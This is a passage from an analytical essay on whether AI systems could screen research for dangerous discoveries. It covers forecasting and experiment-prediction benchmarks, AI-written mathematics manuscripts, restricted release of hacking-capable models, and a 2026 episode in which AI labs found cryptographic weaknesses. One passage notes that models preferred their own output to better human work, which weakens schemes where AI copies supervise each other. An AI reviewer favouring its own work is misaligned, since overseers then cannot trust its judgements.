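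A bigger concern for a screener is that good forecasts may come from market prices, which a regime would not have for a secret discovery. On its market questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price, which already combines the judgement of many bettors. *The copier line* reports that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they saw, and none demonstrably did better. A regime could hardly let the public bet on whether a new battery would cause a revolt, because everyone could see from the odds how much discontent there was.

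Both contests can score only questions that events have already settled, so they cannot test whether an AI system can estimate how much one battery would change the chance of a revolt over the next twenty years. Doing well on short-term questions about the news is weak evidence of that ability, though there would be little reason to trust a system that did badly on them with harder ones.

### Predicting the results of experiments

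Tests on experimental results come closer to what a screener needs, because experiments measure what a single change causes. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) used 200 abstracts from a neuroscience journal, each paired with a version that gave a different but plausible result. Fifteen language models, all now old, picked the real version 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for 171 neuroscientists.

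*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model can predict which of two ideas for improving AI systems will work better. The test has 1,585 pairs of ideas, all published after the model's training data ended. Wen and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on thousands of earlier pairs and let it search for related papers. It was right 77% of the time. On a smaller set of pairs about language processing, it scored 64%, while 25 experts scored 49%, about the same as guessing. It also scored 64% on unpublished ideas.

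Models without the special training did no better than chance on this test, even when they could read the same papers. Newer models may need less of this training, but the result is discouraging for a political screen, which would have very few past outcomes to learn from.

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to a political test. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments with about 105,000 Americans. In a typical experiment, people read one of several messages and then answered questions about their opinions. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, where 1 is perfect. For unpublished studies, which the model could not have seen in training, the correlation was 0.90.

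A regime could use such a system to guess how its subjects would react to a pamphlet. But these experiments measure how individuals respond soon after reading something. They leave out people who wait for others to act first and effects that take years, both of which mattered a great deal for VK in Russia. A better test for a screener would be to have AI systems predict the results of natural experiments, such as how mobile internet affected approval of governments, before economists publish them. Few such studies appear each year, and current models were probably trained on the famous ones.

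### Recognizing a dangerous result

AI systems seem to know enough biology to recognize dangerous work. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) has 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. OpenAI's o3 answered 44% correctly, while virologists averaged 22% on questions chosen to suit their specialities. But solving a laboratory problem is a different skill from spotting the one paper among thousands of ordinary ones that others could misuse. Nobody seems to have published a large comparison of AI systems and experts at that task.

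Such a comparison would need papers already correctly labelled as dangerous or safe, and experts disagree even about famous cases, as the American biosecurity board did over bird flu. It would also need a very large number of papers. If a reviewer catches all of *n* dangerous papers, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Showing that a reviewer misses fewer than 1% therefore takes about 300 dangerous papers and no misses. If dangerous papers were as rare as the manuscripts that the American Society for Microbiology picked out for security review in 2002, someone would have to sort through 2.1 million to find 300. Testers could invent dangerous papers instead, but that would test the reviewer only on dangers they had already thought of.

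*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, 2026) provides some evidence about AI systems' judgement in general. Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own research, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, but in the research tasks, models struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by people.

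An AI reviewer that can't tell which finding in a report is important may well overlook the dangerous one. The models' preference for their own output is also a problem for the arrangement in *AGI and Lock-in*, where supervising copies of an AI researcher approve each insight. Epoch's tasks all came from one organization, and nobody had trained the models specifically to review research. A regime might therefore get better results, but it would still have to check whether it had.

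### 722 manuscripts in a day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that the company withdrew the three because of a sign error. About 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project (2026) in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*.

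A proof checker such as Lean takes a theorem and its proof, written in a formal language, and checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and the accepted axioms. It rejects a proof if a wrong sign breaks a step. It can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that this often takes human experts.

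A proof checker shows whether a result is true, but not how people will use it. For example, Leonhard Euler published a theorem about remainders in 1763, and more than two centuries later Rivest, Shamir and Adleman used it to show that their method of public-key encryption worked.

Good checking could make a screener's work harder. When people can trust a result immediately, they can build on it immediately, so reviewers have less time to think. One person who spent an hour on each of the 722 manuscripts in a single day's release would need 18 working weeks to read them all, and the manuscripts form 260,281 pairs. AI reviewers could read the manuscripts far faster.

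### Testing the model instead of each result

A company can avoid some of this work by measuring what a model can do and restricting the model, rather than reviewing everything it might produce. In April 2026 Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it said was far better at hacking than earlier models. It gave the model only to selected organizations, so they could secure their software before others had similar tools. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was less clear.

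The full restriction on models of this class was brief. On 9 June Anthropic released one for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. OpenAI took a similar approach in September. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model widely but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. Both companies were preparing to go public, so they had reasons to attract customers as well as to reassure governments. The US government may also be restricting models. VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) reports, without naming sources, that the government has rejected or pulled back several.

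One decision about a model covers everything it will later produce, which saves a lot of work when a model can write hundreds of papers. But testers can measure only the abilities they have thought of. Hacking suits this approach because the model either breaks into the practice computer or it doesn't. A regime could test in the same way whether a model can defeat its police network, but it would struggle to design a test for whether a model might come up with an idea that turns half the ruling council against the leader.

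### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

The closest real case to a regime screening AI research came from such tests. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the official "post-quantum" standards, which are newer encryption methods meant to resist quantum computers.

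Officials have confirmed much of this. On 2 December the NSA, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, advised operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. The NSA (2026) said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use, but did not name the companies or the systems. In a statement that day, quoted by Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*, the NSA and two other US cybersecurity offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid.

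Other parts of the story rest on unnamed sources. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a New York Times article. According to that article, the NSA had asked both companies weeks earlier to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but says it is unclear whether all the companies agreed. He says at least three companies had talked privately with the government since the summer, with Google less involved than the other two. He also reports that officials feared China might steal the work.

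In their joint statement, the companies announced no pause and defended testing their models' cryptographic abilities, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time. On 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had requested a pause and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). It is still uncertain whether the agency made the request.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Status |
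|---|---|---|
| From the summer | At least three AI companies warn the government privately | Two companies confirm warnings but give no dates; the rest is reported |
| Weeks before 3 December | The NSA asks for a pause in research | Reported; the NSA disputes it |
| 2 December | The NSA urges a faster move to new encryption | Confirmed |
| 4 December | The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues against slowing research | Published under her name |
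| 5 December | OpenAI and Anthropic describe their findings in outline | Confirmed |
| 8 December | The NSA says it is not slowing AI | Reported as the agency's position |

The companies and the government kept the details secret, but rumours were already spreading that AI had nearly solved a famous problem in computer science that bears on encryption. On 30 November Anthropic published unrelated research on a theoretical attack against some post-quantum methods, and the NSA's warning came two days later. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even security experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was, and that the price of Bitcoin plunged. The statement of 5 December was partly meant to calm people. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) took it as a strong sign that a collapse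 of encryption was not imminent.

Officials had good reason to issue the warning, because people won't replace their encryption unless someone tells them to. But every rival laboratory also learned from it that there was something to find and that AI could find it. With the atomic bomb, Georgy Flerov had to infer from the papers missing from American journals that there was something to find.

### A danger in an expected place

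The specialists recognized this danger under unusually good conditions. Cryptography was already a sensitive field, and the NSA had tried to review outsiders' work on it in the 1970s and 1980s. In September, Pimpale (2026) had warned publicly in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that AI-powered mathematics might break public-key encryption. The companies were testing their models for this kind of ability, so they knew what a dangerous result would look like before they had one.

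It also helped that each result could be judged by its effect on systems in use. Anthropic published two other sets of findings about cryptography in 2026. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks that Mythos Preview helped to find, and notes that they did not affect any production systems. The attack Anthropic published in November would have needed impossibly large resources to threaten systems in use. The company withheld the details of the findings that did affect such systems. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* explains that the effect is sometimes easy to check, because when a complete attack takes only a few hours, anyone can run the code to see whether it works. Subtler attacks take expert judgement, but the question still has a technical answer. A computer test cannot show whether a new battery would bring down a government.

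No one had to imagine an unexpected use for a weakness in encryption either, since an attacker would use it to read or forge messages. The armies that rejected dynamite and the researchers who altered mousepox had to look beyond their own purposes to see other uses. There is no sign that any of the 722 mathematics manuscripts is dangerous, but if one had a dangerous use in a distant field, probably nobody would know yet.

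The reviewers were also lucky that a defence already existed, so they only needed to delay the spread of the methods while people changed their encryption. Bostrom recommends this strategy for dangerous technologies. The two companies plan to finish changing their own systems in the first half of 2027. Others will take longer, and the NSA says that some devices may need new hardware. It also says that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. A few years of secrecy would still help a lot. By contrast, a regime with no defence against an idea it feared would have to keep the idea secret for as long as it wanted to rule.

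### Early detection and parallel discovery

The government learned of the findings early, which is the encouraging part of this case for a regime. The findings came from models that the public could not use, and the companies reported them voluntarily. If VandeHei is right about the dates, they then stayed secret for months. When Fermi and Szilard tried to hold back papers on fission in 1939, they had to persuade physicists in several countries one by one. In 2026 the US government had to deal with only a few companies, whose researchers had found the weaknesses during planned tests.

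Discouragingly, two laboratories found weaknesses separately, both in what they called "recent months". They have not said whether the weaknesses were the same. If they were, the second discovery probably came within months of the first, whereas Cocks's method of public-key encryption stayed unknown outside GCHQ's circle for about four years.

Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, wants companies to be careful about what they disclose but opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a pause would delay defenders without stopping their adversaries. Her company sells encryption products, and the AI companies that cited her have their own reasons to continue, but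 the history of public-key encryption supports her argument. It is weaker against a short pause if the laboratories that pause are well ahead of everyone else.

A weakness is likely to stay secret for less time when more laboratories are looking for it. Suppose that four laboratories outside the agreement are looking for the same weakness, and that each would take two years on average to find it, with an equal chance in every month. The first would find it after six months on average. The secret would have about a 31% chance of lasting seven months, roughly until the two companies have changed their systems, and about a 2% chance of lasting two years. With only one outside laboratory, those chances would be 75% and 37%.

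The calculation assumes that the laboratories make progress independently, but they train similar models on similar data. When one company's model becomes able to find a weakness, the others' models may soon be able to find it too. Similar AI researchers would tend to make the same discoveries at about the same time, just as similar AI reviewers would overlook the same dangers.

A world regime that owned every laboratory would receive all of these discoveries, and its reviewers might notice in a second one a danger they had missed the first time. It would also need to stop anyone else from running a model capable of the same work. That is feasible while such models need large data centres, which are hard to hide. But the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling, so the regime would have to keep lowering the limit on private computing power.
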